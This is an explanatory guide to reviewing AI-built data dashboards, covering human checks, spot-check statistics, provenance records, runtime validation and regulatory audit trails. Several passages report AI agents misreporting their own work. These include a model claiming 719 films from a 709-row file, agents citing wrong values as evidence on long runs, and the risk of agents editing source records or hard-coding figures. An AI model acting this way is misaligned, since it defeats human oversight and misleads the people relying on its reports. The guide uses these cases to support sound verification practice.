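Each report should come with evidence that the tester can rerun. *Veritas* (2026) shows how much difference this can make, though it concerns programs that grade AI agents' work, not charts. In one benchmark, an AI auditor made 715 reports that cited real code, but only 158 survived a second model's attempts to refute them. The researchers count a problem as confirmed only after running an example that demonstrates it, which they did for 70 of the findings. For a dashboard, such an example would be a query whose result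 differs from the displayed value.

The reviewer's own checks can also be wrong. *VerifierBench* (2026) asked agents to write programs that check other agents' work, and the programs were worse at accepting valid work than at rejecting invalid work. Most of the wrong rejections that the researchers analysed came from checkers that rejected everything. A tester can catch such a checker by running it on one display known to be right.

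Once the tester has confirmed a fault, an agent can be allowed to edit the tool's code. The request should name only that fault, and the agent should work on a copy. *When Visual Critique Helps and Hurts* (2026) warns that even an apparently accurate description of a chart can lead to an unnecessary or overly broad edit. The tester should therefore review the changed lines and rerun the earlier tests, including those for figures the edit wasn't meant to affect.

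The source data need stricter protection than the code. If an agent "corrects" a stored record to match the display, the two will agree, and comparing them will no longer reveal the error. An agent that finds a suspicious record should report the current value, the proposed value and the reason, and leave the change to someone who can check what happened.

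## Review by people

People probably check AI-made displays most often by looking for anything that seems wrong. Comparing the display with the source data is rarer, even among professionals.

For *Vibe Analysis*, researchers interviewed 18 members of the Data Visualization Society, a worldwide community of people who make charts, in September and October 2025. Seventeen of them raised concerns about errors, and several said they never fully trusted a model's output. These are some of the checks they mentioned:

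| Check | Practitioners (of 18) |
|---|---|
| Looking for visible errors | 8 |
| Spot-checking a few values | 5 |
| Checking summary statistics, such as the highest and lowest values | 5 |
| Running the code | 4 |
| Comparing with the raw data | 3 |
| Reading the code | 2 |

The interviews lasted about half an hour, so people may have left out some of their checks. They may also have described good habits that they don't always keep. Some of them don't write code, and a chatbot that returns only a finished chart often doesn't show the code anyway.

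Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Visualizing*, recorded what people did instead of relying on their own accounts of it. They gave 20 people aged 18 to 30, none trained in visualization, three tasks each to do with ChatGPT and a dataset about films or cars, with no time limit. The 60 sessions produced 178 charts, of which the researchers judged 22 unusable and another 20 barely usable. Participants were fairly happy with the results, rating their confidence at 3.7 out of 5 and their satisfaction at 3.9.

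In all 60 sessions, the researchers saw only three attempts to verify the data. Participants mostly asked ChatGPT for its equations or how it had combined the figures, so the check relied on the same model that had made the chart. Two other participants received almost identical line charts of film budgets and takings, but with opposite trends, because ChatGPT had plotted the yearly average in one and the yearly total in the other. Asking how it had combined the figures might have revealed this difference.

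The researchers also gave the 60 opening requests to Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose charts had fewer design flaws. But Claude reported analysing 719 films from a file with 709 rows, and in another answer it described a "strong downward slope" on an empty chart. A reviewer could have caught the first error by counting the rows and the second by looking at the chart.

Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026), in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, observed ten biologists who study how cells are arranged in tissue. Each spent about an hour working on their own data with Claude Science, an analysis tool running on Claude Opus 5 or Opus 4.8. The researchers counted 104 glances at results, 75 close inspections and 22 returns to a result for another look. All ten biologists said they would not trust a result they couldn't see, even with a full explanation and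 the code.

Close inspection was sometimes difficult. Four of the biologists opened a separate image viewer because the agent produced only static pictures, and one of them got a working view 24 minutes after the first failed attempt. The biologists who inspected results most closely also expected the least help from such agents. With ten people, the study can't show whether inspecting the results lowered their expectations or whether sceptics inspect more. It also didn't measure whether closer inspection led to more accurate judgements.

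### Why people miss wrong figures

People looking at a display can catch a wrong value only if it looks wrong. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75 per cent said they check AI output at least sometimes. A quarter compare it with other sources, and 11 per cent check when something looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. The researchers warn that people who wait for something suspicious may not check output that contains only subtle errors.

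Experimental evidence from a different task suggests that reviewers miss small errors more often than large ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 55 per cent of the ratings that were four points off, but only 29 per cent of those two points off. Overall they caught 44 per cent of the wrong ratings, and they also rejected 10 per cent of the correct ones. More people are likely to miss a dashboard figure that is 10 per cent too high than one that is ten times too high.

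Expert knowledge can even help someone explain an error away. One of the biologists attributed some unusually large cells to the type of tissue, when in fact the agent had used an unsuitable method for finding the edges of the cells. Marai, Baaden and colleagues (2026) report in *Healthy skepticism in AI* that clinicians unconditionally trusted a medical model's predictions, including some that the research team knew were wrong. This report is based on the team's experience, not a controlled test.

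There is less evidence for the effect of polish. Eight of the 20 novices in Lee and colleagues' study linked their trust to how clear the charts looked, even when the charts had flaws they hadn't noticed. Dhanoa, Dai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 dashboard experts in 14 countries between November 2025 and August 2026 for *The Future of Visualization Dashboards in the Age of Generative AI*. Seven said AI-made charts look convincing but are hard to verify. One participant's two examples closely match errors that Cotgreave has published, so they don't count as separate evidence.

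These accounts make it plausible that people check results less carefully when the display looks polished, but neither study tested this. Researchers could test it directly by showing the same wrong figure to one group in a polished dashboard and to another in a plain table, then comparing how many people in each group noticed the error.

Repeated revision probably also lowers attention. Someone who asks for a bigger title looks at the title, and starts to take for granted a headline figure that was there in the last five versions. Each successful change may also make the tool seem more reliable, since seven of the novices took ChatGPT's ability to follow instructions as a reason to trust it. Some of Kelley and colleagues' respondents said they stopped checking AI output as they came to trust it. None of these studies measured whether checking declines from one revision to the next.

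*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that participants who trusted the AI more also accepted more of its answers, with a correlation of 0.57. Trust was highest in the group that received supporting information written by a language model rather than another kind, such as a PDF. The correlation doesn't show that trust caused the acceptance, but it's a good reason to let reviewers see the source data before they read the model's explanation of why its figures are right.

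### What random spot checks achieve

Suppose a dashboard displays 40 values, two of which are wrong, and a reviewer picks five at random to compare with the source data. The chance that the first wrong value is among the 35 unchecked ones is 35/40. If it is, the chance that the second is also unchecked is 34/39. The chance of missing both is therefore:

**(35/40) × (34/39) = 0.76**

So the reviewer has only a 24 per cent chance of finding any error. The same calculation gives the results for more checks:

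| Values checked | Chance of finding at least one error | Chance of finding both |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% | 1% |
| 10 | 44% | 6% |
| 20 | 76% | 24% |
| 27 | 90% | 45% |

A reviewer must check 27 values, about two-thirds of the dashboard, to have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of the two errors. Even then, the reviewer is as likely to find only one as to find both, so finding a wrong value is a reason to keep checking after repairing it.

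The table assumes that the reviewer recognises every wrong value they check, which is reasonable if they recalculate it from the source data. Looking at a value without recalculating it is much less reliable. If reviewers caught only 44 per cent of wrong values this way, as in *EduPanel*, they would find an error about half the time by looking at 27 values.

### Choosing what to check

A reviewer can do better by starting with the values that are most likely to be wrong or would do the most harm:

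- **Headline figures**, because people act on them and a model may have typed them in.
- **Extremes**, such as the highest and lowest values, zeros, blanks, and the first and last dates. Duplicate records can create a false peak, and missing records a false low.
- **Recently edited parts**, along with anything that uses the same data.

Suppose ten of the 40 values fit this description, and the reviewer checks five of those ten. If one of the two errors is in the group, the reviewer has a 50 per cent chance of finding it. If both are, the chance of finding at least one rises to 78 per cent. If neither is, the reviewer will miss both, so it makes sense to add a few random checks from the other 30. Three such checks would then give the reviewer a 19 per cent chance of finding at least one error.

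The gain from choosing which values to check depends on how well the reviewer guesses where the errors are. If the ten chosen values contain only a quarter of the errors, as expected by chance, checking them is no more likely to find an error than checking ten at random. Choosing may still be worthwhile, since an error in a headline usually does more harm than one in a footnote.

*No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) shows how much a good ranking can help reviewers find errors. The researchers built an artificial collection of scientific measurements in which 15 per cent of the records were wrong, and had a program rank the records by how suspicious they were. Reviewing the top tenth of the list found 64 per cent of the errors, while a random tenth would have found 10 per cent and a perfect ranking 67 per cent. A real dashboard won't have such a well-tuned ranking, and the errors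 the program's detectors missed were concentrated among plausible values.

It also helps to spread checks across queries. Suppose the 40 values come from eight queries, five values each, and one faulty query makes all five of its values wrong. Checking eight values at random has a 69 per cent chance of finding an error, but checking one from each query is certain to find one. The reviewer needs to know which values come from the same query, and a coding agent can list this.

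### Organising a review

A review is more reliable if people agree beforehand who will do what. The following arrangement suits a dashboard that several people will use, and a small team can write it down in a page of notes.

**One named person owns the tool.** The owner decides what each figure means, receives reports of errors and can take the dashboard down. Without an owner, each user may assume that someone else has checked the dashboard. The owner need not have built it, but must understand the business well enough to settle questions such as whether cancelled orders count as revenue. Dhanoa and colleagues recommend showing on the dashboard who owns it, what data it depends on and whether anyone still maintains it. A dashboard without an owner is a good candidate for retirement.

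**Someone writes down expectations before seeing the display.** An expectation is a rough range for a figure, based on information from outside the tool. For example, a shop that posts about 25 parcels a week should have had roughly 540 orders from January to May. A dashboard that shows 100 orders fails this check before anyone writes a query. A reviewer who sees the 100 first can easily think of a reason for it, as the biologist did with the large cells.

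A reviewer's expectations are too rough to catch small errors, and sometimes they are wrong. The reviewer should therefore recalculate a surprising figure before asking the agent to "fix" it. Asking the agent to make a number look more normal could lead it to hard-code a value, which is the kind of problem the review is meant to find.

The reviewer should be someone who didn't build the tool, because builders know what they asked for and tend to see it on the screen. The reviewer should receive the definitions, the expectations and access to the source data, and should start without the builder's tour of the dashboard. It's better to give the reviewer a list of values to recalculate and ask for the results in writing, because a general request to "have a look" isn't enough. All four hosts of Chart Chat saw the pension dashboard, but the error was found only after someone asked directly whether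 the dashboard had any errors.

Someone building a tool alone can ask a colleague to check only the headline figures. If nobody is available, they can at least write down what they expect the tool to show before its first version exists.

**Someone rechecks the tool after every AI edit.** One participant in *Vibe Analysis* asked a model to shade certain states on a map, and it missed one. When asked to add it, the model also shaded the Eastern seaboard, and while correcting that, it coloured in all the Canadian provinces. Lee and colleagues counted 16 attempts to make a cluttered chart easier to read, and 11 failed. One participant said that a single adjustment had "completely wrecked the entire chart".

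A reviewer can check an edit to the tool without repeating the full review by listing all the displayed values before and after the edit, using the same fixed copy of the data, and comparing the two lists. If the request was to change a colour, all the values should match. If it was to exclude cancelled orders, the revenue figures should change and the stock figures should not. The reviewer then recalculates the values that changed and investigates any that changed unexpectedly or should have changed but didn't. This comparison can't reveal errors that were already there, so the first review has to be more thorough.

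**The owner signs off before other people rely on it.** A dashboard that one person uses to explore an idea can do without this. The time to require it is when the dashboard goes to a manager, a client or the rest of the team. A sign-off should cover one version and state what the reviewer did and didn't check, for example:

> The head of sales owns the orders dashboard. The accountant, who did not build it, reviewed the 14 May version and recalculated all four headline figures and eight others from the database. The accountant did not check the customer map. Another review is due after any edit, and by 14 August at the latest.

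The "not checked" line matters because colleagues may otherwise take the approval to cover the whole page.

### A health-survey dashboard

The journalist Jaemark Tordecilla describes spending a week building a public dashboard for the Philippines' 2025 National Demographic and Health Survey in the Reuters Institute's *I vibe coded a complex data visualisation and analysis dashboard*. Tordecilla used two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to turn a complicated set of spreadsheets into maps, charts and written findings.

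Tordecilla checked the imported data every time an agent produced a map or chart. The numbers were mostly right, but the agents sometimes left out the notes attached to a table. When Tordecilla split one sheet into several pages, the agent guessed at a description for each new page, and these needed checking too. A comparison of numbers alone would have missed both problems.

Other errors took local knowledge to recognise. Iloilo City is geographically inside Iloilo province but politically independent of it, so an early map of the province left the city out, which someone unfamiliar with the Philippines might not have noticed. When Claude Code tried to correct this kind of problem, it repeatedly drew such cities out at sea, an error that was obvious without local knowledge.

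Looking at the screen also led Tordecilla to a fault in the program's structure. Updates to one page weren't appearing because the page had two pieces of code for drawing the map, and the agent was editing one while the server delivered the other. Anyone who reviewed only the edited code would have approved a change that users never saw. A few pages also had data written directly into their HTML.

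Tordecilla then gave every page the same structure. A script extracts the data from the original spreadsheet into a separate file, and a standard template displays it. The template includes a plain data table, which makes it quick to check the extraction and lets readers see the numbers behind a chart. This structure also made it easier to tell whether an error was in the data or in the drawing code.

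Tordecilla set up an AI fact-checker for the written findings. At first it checked one claim at a time, but this removed context and led to repetitive rewrites, so Tordecilla had it check whole blocks of text instead. On long runs the agents began to take shortcuts, such as citing a nearby but wrong value as evidence. Tordecilla then required the exact location and value for every piece of evidence, and added scripts that rejected any report without them. Of the 273 blocks, the final check rated 258 as supported, 12 as mostly supported, two as partly supported and one as unsupported.

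A model produced those ratings, so they aren't an error rate, but they reduced the manual work by identifying 15 blocks that needed attention first. Next time, Tordecilla would run the fact-checker on each page as soon as it had its text, instead of on one large batch at the end.

The project had a clear owner who knew the subject and checked the work throughout. By Tordecilla's account, nobody independently reviewed the figures. A physician, a sociologist and a journalist tried the dashboard, but their comments were about how useful it would be. Because the dashboard was meant to be a public source of health statistics, it would have been worth asking one of them to recalculate a dozen values from the original spreadsheets.

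### Does review cancel the time saved?

One objection to checking is that it uses up the time people save by using AI. Some of Kelley and colleagues' respondents gave this as their reason for not checking. Five of the dashboard experts said that AI improved their work or let them attempt more without necessarily making them faster, and six said that evaluating many AI-generated designs is laborious.

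The objection is sometimes right. If someone needs one figure once and has to calculate it from scratch to check it, they might as well have done that instead of using the tool.

Review is easier to justify for a dashboard because people use it many times. At five minutes each, 27 checks take two and a quarter hours, and a well-chosen dozen take one hour. That is a small part of the time needed to build most dashboards by hand, and dozens of people may use the dashboard for months. One of the biologists said that a figure the agent had made used to take one or two days to produce, which is far longer than an hour's review. Hand-built dashboards also need checking, so only the extra checking counts against using AI.

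The amount of review can also vary with the stakes, following the earlier rule of comparing the effort a check takes with the expected loss from an error. If a team can't spare an hour to review an important dashboard, it can remove the figures nobody uses so that there are fewer values to check.

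## Recording where each value came from and stopping on errors

Someone has to decide to run each of the checks described so far, and a check can't reveal a fault that first appears after it is run. People who build a tool can make disagreements between its display and its data easier to notice in daily use by having it store where each displayed value came from and show an error when something goes wrong. A coding agent can write most of the code for this if asked.

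### What to store for each value

Provenance is a record of which data and which operations produced a displayed value. For a shop's March revenue, a useful record might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Source | `orders` table in the live database |
| Query | The exact SQL that the tool ran |
| Filters | Placed in March, New York time; not cancelled |
| Row counts | 530 read, 390 outside March, 6 cancelled, 134 used |
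| Code version | The identifier of the saved version that ran |
| Time | Last data import at 09:00, calculation at 09:05 |

Builders can easily forget the row counts. *Separating Statistical Inference from Experimental Runtime* (2026) lists what a reproducible run should record, including counts of everything the program skipped or dropped. In the energy example from McNutt and colleagues, a count beside each year's total would have shown that far fewer countries contributed to the 2012 figure. For the dashboard that left out 430 orders, the record would have shown exactly 100 rows read, a round number that would have suggested a problem.

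In *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook*, Penkov and Shen (2026) traced 26 values that people had typed into a materials laboratory's database. Thirteen matched what the software extracted from the attached files, four differed, and there was nothing to compare the other nine with. One hardness reading was 14.1 gigapascals in the database, but rereading the file gave 8.97. The database didn't record which version of the reading program had produced a value. For 62 per cent of files, it had no fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if the contents do. Without such records, nobody could tell from the database whether the file, the program or the choice of measurements had changed.

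They then labeled every value by its origin: "Reader" if a program extracted it from a file, "Derived" if the server calculated it from other values, "Manual" if a person typed it, and "Unknown" if it came without a source. Editing an extracted value by hand changes its label to "Manual". A similar rule on Steve's pension dashboard would have labeled the hard-coded 2008 "Unknown".

An automatic check later repeats each extraction or calculation and flags any value that has changed. In two trial studies, AI agents stored 46 values and the check found no changes. A separate script that worked from the raw files closely matched 44 values and came within 10 per cent on the other two. Penkov and Shen built the system and ran both trials, so the results show that it can work but not how well it would work elsewhere. The automatic check reuses the original reading program, so it can detect later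 changes but not mistakes the program has always made.

### Who writes the record

Poličar and colleagues published a chart-generation workflow in May 2026 in which the model Qwen3.5-27B writes code that draws a chart and records how it did so. The record covers the variables, how the chart represents them, and any transformations, filters, aggregations and row counts. A later step uses this record to write a description, which keeps the text close to the chart the code actually drew. The researchers made 1,500 charts from 74 public datasets this way. They caution that their automatic checks look for visible problems and don't guarantee correct data.

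The same code draws the chart and writes the record, so one fault can affect both. A line such as `rows_used = 530` is also a hard-coded value, and it will be wrong once the number of rows changes. The code should count the rows each time it runs.

It's safer still if the agent doesn't write the record. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a research assistant in which the surrounding application logs each of the agent's actions, with the time, the model and the files read or written. The agent has no tool for writing to this log. The application labels the link between a step and a file "observed" if it detected the step changing the file, "inferred" if a neighbouring step could have made the change, and "declared" if the only evidence is the model's own statement. It also warns the user when a note cites a chart that has since changed.

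The company that makes the product wrote the paper, and the paper's comparison with two rival products didn't test this log. The log also doesn't yet record which software packages were installed. Still, keeping the log separate from the agent is a sensible precaution, given how often agents have misreported their own work. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that recording tools exist but that agents rarely complete and reconcile the records on their own. For a dashboard, the database's query log can provide much of this record, as long as the agent's account can't edit it.

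### From a bar to its rows

The record in the table above describes the operations behind a whole figure. *Provenance for Interactive Visualizations* (2018) calls this coarse-grained provenance. Fine-grained provenance links each result to the individual records that produced it, so that a reader can click on a bar and see its rows. A query can collect those links as it runs:

```sql
SELECT region, SUM(amount) AS total, COUNT(*) AS row_count,
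       ARRAY_AGG(id) AS order_ids
FROM orders
GROUP BY region;
```

If this query also had the faulty join to the payments table, any order paid in two instalments would appear twice in `order_ids`. Someone who clicked the bar for North could see the duplicate without reading any SQL.

A simpler design runs a new query to fetch the rows only when somebody clicks a bar. But that query returns the rows that should be behind the bar, which may differ from the ones the tool used. Storing the links between each bar and its rows avoids this problem, and it needn't be slow. *Smoke* (2018) describes a database engine that aims to capture such links with negligible overhead, and *Provenance for Interactive Visualizations* reports response times under 100 milliseconds on 123.5 million flight records.

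Some research systems trace the links automatically by analysing the program. *Linked visualisations via Galois dependencies* (2021) describes a method for tracing a selected part of a chart back to the inputs that contributed to it. In an example from *Cognacy Queries over Dependence Graphs for Transparent Visualisations* (2024), a chart shows methane emissions from farming, and the table beside it hides every row that the chart doesn't use, so the reader can confirm that only farming data went into the chart.

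Written summaries can have the same links. *AI-Assisted Authoring for Transparent, Data-Driven Documents* (Piscitelli, De Rosa and Pake, 2026) describes an AI tool that finds numbers and phrases such as "largest" or "growing" in a text and tries to write a query that produces each one. The query then replaces the typed words, and readers can hover over the result to see the data behind it. This should expose many false statements, because a sensible query won't produce them. The tool might still find a contrived query that does, so the writer has to read the queries before accepting them.

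### What the PROV standard provides

PROV is a standard way to write provenance records, published in 2013 by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets many of the web's technical standards. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as a dataset or a chart. An activity is something that happens over time and uses or produces entities, such as a calculation. An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for what happened. This is a short record for the shop's revenue figure:

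```
entity(ex:orders)
entity(ex:marchRevenue)
activity(ex:calculate)
used(ex:calculate, ex:orders, -)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:marchRevenue, ex:calculate, -)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:marchRevenue, ex:orders)
```

The last line makes a stronger claim than the two before it. *PROV-DM* gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The artist used the paint, but the painting doesn't derive from it. Similarly, a program can read the `orders` table and then display a number that someone typed into the code. The `used` and `wasGeneratedBy` lines would be true, but the `wasDerivedFrom` line would be false. Under PROV, whoever creates the record is responsible for establishing that a derivation took place.

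The PROV standard lets different systems exchange and combine their records. It doesn't collect the information or check that it is true, and it has to be extended to cover an AI model's decisions. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) describes one such extension, PROV-AGENT, which adds prompts, responses and decisions. A team with one dashboard can manage with a plain table of the six fields listed earlier. PROV is more useful when several organisations handle the data.

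### Checking each operation before it runs

A record can also help a program catch a mistake before it affects the result. RADAR, the system that Yan and colleagues built to reduce silent errors, sits between an AI agent and the data and carries out the agent's operations. It works in five steps:

1. RADAR examines the available files, noting what each contains and whether it has seen all of the contents or only part. A model then selects the files and passages that bear on the question.
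2. The agent submits its operations in a fixed form. There are eight types, including `Scan`, which loads a table, `Probe`, which lists the values in a column, and `Query`, which runs SQL. A query has to name its input tables.
3. RADAR compares each operation with what it has already observed about those tables. If they clearly conflict, it rejects the operation and explains why.
4. Otherwise it runs the operation and records the result, including the columns and row count. If a filter or join returns no rows, RADAR adds a diagnosis but lets the agent decide, since an empty result can be correct.
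5. The agent uses this feedback to revise its work or submit an answer. RADAR checks that the answer has the required form.

One task used the pair of top-five rankings described earlier. Merging them without a pairing rule produces 5 × 5 = 25 rows. RADAR already had information that both tables had several rows, so it rejected the merge before it ran. It accepts such a merge only if the agent adds a pairing rule or confirms that every combination is intended. The agent then paired the entries by rank.

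In another example, a query keeps only the rows where the country is "United States". RADAR rejects the filter if it has a complete list of the column's values and "United States" isn't on it. The list is complete when:

**0 < d ≤ τ and |L| = |set(L)| = d**

Here *d* is the number of distinct values in the column, excluding blanks, *L* is the list that `Probe` returned, and *τ* is the most values RADAR will list in full. The formula requires the list to have *d* entries with no repeats. If the column has two distinct values and the list is "USA" and "Canada", the list is complete, so RADAR rejects "United States" and shows the agent both values. If the agent had seen only the first few rows, RADAR would have let the query run, because "United States" might have appeared further down.

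This check can't catch a filter that uses a real value but still misses records. In an invented example from McNutt and colleagues, a chart compares sales of A and B, but many of A's sales are recorded under a lower-case "a". A filter for "A" would pass RADAR's check because that value exists. The chart would show B well ahead, although A sold more.

Yan and colleagues compared RADAR with DS-STAR, the agent from their audit, on the same 1,054 tasks. Both used a preview version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

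| Outcome | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Silent errors | 405 | 289 |
| Tasks with no result | 84 | 24 |
| Silent errors, as a share of results delivered | 41.8% | 28.1% |
| Transformation errors, as a share of results delivered | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| Scope or selection errors, as a share of results delivered | 17.6% | 15.6% |

With runtime validation turned off, RADAR made 377 silent errors, so most of the improvement depended on the checks and feedback. But the checks weren't enough by themselves, since RADAR made 409 silent errors when the researchers kept them and removed the initial evidence from the files.

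RADAR greatly reduced transformation errors, such as faulty merges, because these are often visible in the row counts. It hardly reduced errors of scope or selection. A program can detect a missing value in a column, but if the data contains two years, it can't determine which one the user meant. Determining that would require something like the written definition that a tester prepares for reconciliation.

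Despite its extra checks, RADAR failed to deliver a result less often than DS-STAR. On the mixed file collections of KramaBench, it took an average of 89 seconds per task, compared with 307 for DS-STAR. It correctly answered 81 per cent of easy financial questions, compared with DS-STAR's 86 per cent, and 47 per cent of hard ones, compared with 23 per cent. These are the developers' own results. More than a quarter of the results RADAR delivered were still silently wrong.

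An ordinary dashboard can include simple versions of both checks:

```python
if country not in COUNTRIES_WE_SELL_TO:
    raise ValueError(f"Unknown country: {country}")

sales = orders.merge(payments, on="order_id",
                     how="left", validate="one_to_one")
```

The first check uses a fixed list of countries because a country with no orders this month may still be a valid choice. In the second check, the `validate` setting in pandas, a common Python library, stops the merge if an order number appears twice in either table. An order with two instalments will therefore cause an error instead of being counted twice. Adding up each order's payments before merging prevents this error. The `how="left"` setting keeps orders that have no payment yet.

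### Rules for the running tool

If data are missing, the tool should never fill the gap with an invented value or with a zero that looks like a result. It should tell the user that the data are missing:

```js
try {
  const result = await fetchSales();
  drawChart(result.rows);
  showNote("Data imported at " + result.importedAt);
} catch (err) {
  clearChart();
  showNote("Sales data unavailable");
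  reportError(err);
}
```

Without `clearChart()`, the previous chart could stay on the screen after an update fails, and users would think it was current. When some data fails to load, every figure that depends on it should show an error, but the rest of the page can still be displayed. For example, if sales for the North region don't load, the national total should also show an error, because the sum of the remaining regions would look like a complete national total.

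Sample data need a label on the chart itself, so that the label also appears in screenshots. The label should depend on a marker stored with the sample records, because somebody may remove a label typed into the page while the sample data are still there. Ideally, the live version contains no sample data.

Each figure also needs a time stamp. The time of the last successful import is more useful than the time the browser last refreshed, which many pages show. If the nightly import stopped on Tuesday, such a page opened on Friday could show Friday's time above Tuesday's data.

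Limits on plausible values can stop other mistakes. Penkov and Shen found a coating with a recorded thickness of 319.4 metres, because someone had chosen the wrong unit. Their revised software lets administrators set a minimum and maximum for each kind of value. It rejects an agent's entry outside that range unless the agent explicitly overrides the limit. On a dashboard, leaving overrides to a person would be safer.

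Finally, the tool needs a scheduled reconciliation, in which a separate program compares the displayed figures with the source data. If they disagree, the program should alert the owner and replace the disputed figure with a warning. In the earlier example of the weekly stock order, an error that lasted ten weeks had an expected cost of $200. A weekly reconciliation that caught the error after one bad order would reduce this to $20.

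False alarms are the main practical difficulty. If the program checks 40 figures a day and each check has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the owner will get about 12 a month and may start to ignore them. New orders that arrive between the two readings are a likely cause, so both calculations should only count orders up to the same time, such as midnight. The program can also repeat a failed comparison a few minutes later before alerting anyone.

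If there is no alarm, the figures may agree, or the reconciliation may have stopped running. The audit described earlier passed 67 empty checks for months. After every reconciliation, the tool can send the number of figures compared to a second, very simple program, which alerts the owner if the message doesn't arrive or the number is too low. The owner should also put a wrong figure into a test copy now and then to confirm that the alarm works.

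### Does provenance make a figure trustworthy?

W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) lists deciding whether to trust information as one use of provenance. In its main example, a blogger called Betty suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime statistics and looks up the chart's provenance. In an earlier draft of the primer, by Belhajjame, Deus and colleagues (2013), she finds nothing wrong with how a separate company, Chart Generators Inc, compiled the chart. She then opens the government dataset behind it and sees that one ZIP code is missing. The record helps her find where to look, but she has to suspect an error first and then inspect the data herself.

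The time stamps are also useful after an error is discovered. In the draft's example, the first chart dates from 2 March 2012 and the corrected one from 1 April, so the government agency can tell that the wrong chart was in circulation for about a month. A dashboard's owner could use the same information to find decisions that relied on a wrong figure.

A complete record can also describe a poor calculation. In one of Penkov and Shen's trials, the measured thickness of a coating depended on which two areas of a scan the software compared. The stored values ranged from 316 to 358 nanometres, but other choices of area gave values from 230 to 770. The notebook stores the exact areas, so anyone can reproduce the result, but that doesn't show that they were the right areas to compare.

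Readers may also trust a source without examining it. Participants in *Trustworthy by Design* (2025), a study of how people judge charts, relied on a few features and may have overlooked others. One participant mentioned source citations in four of five responses. In a pilot for *Vistrust* (2023), participants rated their trust in a visualization without examining it, so the researchers made later participants look at it for at least 15 seconds. If people treat dashboards the same way, a link marked "source" could make them more confident in a wrong figure.

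*Human-Data Interaction, Exploration, and Visualization Systems in the AI Era* (Fekete, Hu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which means acting on a result. It calls reliance appropriate when it matches what the system can do. By that standard, a good provenance display helps people reject wrong figures and accept right ones, and higher trust ratings would be poor evidence that the display works.

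Recording where each value came from probably helps most by making values quicker to check. With the query and row counts, a reviewer can check a figure in minutes, and a program can check it every night. Many users won't open a detailed record, so the tool should show the row count and import time beside the figure and keep the rest one click away.

### Records that regulators require

In some fields, organisations have to keep records of this kind by law. Section 11.10 of Title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, which the government publishes online as the eCFR, covers electronic records under the rules of the Food and Drug Administration. It requires organisations to:

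- validate their systems for accuracy, reliability and the ability to detect invalid or altered records
- be able to give inspectors accurate and complete copies
- restrict access to authorised people
- keep secure, computer-generated audit trails that record the date and time of users' entries and actions.

The same requirements appear in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), so they are much older than vibe coding. An audit trail shows who changed a stored record and when, but not whether a dashboard calculated a total correctly from those records. The requirement to validate the system addresses that more directly. Penkov and Shen say that audit trails in regulated pharmaceutical work must preserve the old value when someone replaces it, which their own notebook doesn't do.

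The European Union is revising its equivalent rules for medicine manufacturers. The draft of Annex 11, on computer systems, strengthens controls on data integrity and audit trails, according to *Joint stakeholders consultation on the revision of Chapter 4* by PIC/S, an international body of medicines inspectors. A new Annex 22 sets requirements for AI in manufacturing. GMP Publishing's *EMA new plans for the EU GMP Guide* lists the Annex 11 revision for the last quarter of 2026.

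These rules don't cover a shop's sales dashboard, but they may cover a vibe-coded page that handles drug-trial or manufacturing records, even if its builder thinks of it as a quick internal tool. The page's owner should check with the organisation's compliance staff before anyone uses it. Teams in other regulated fields, such as banking, should do the same.
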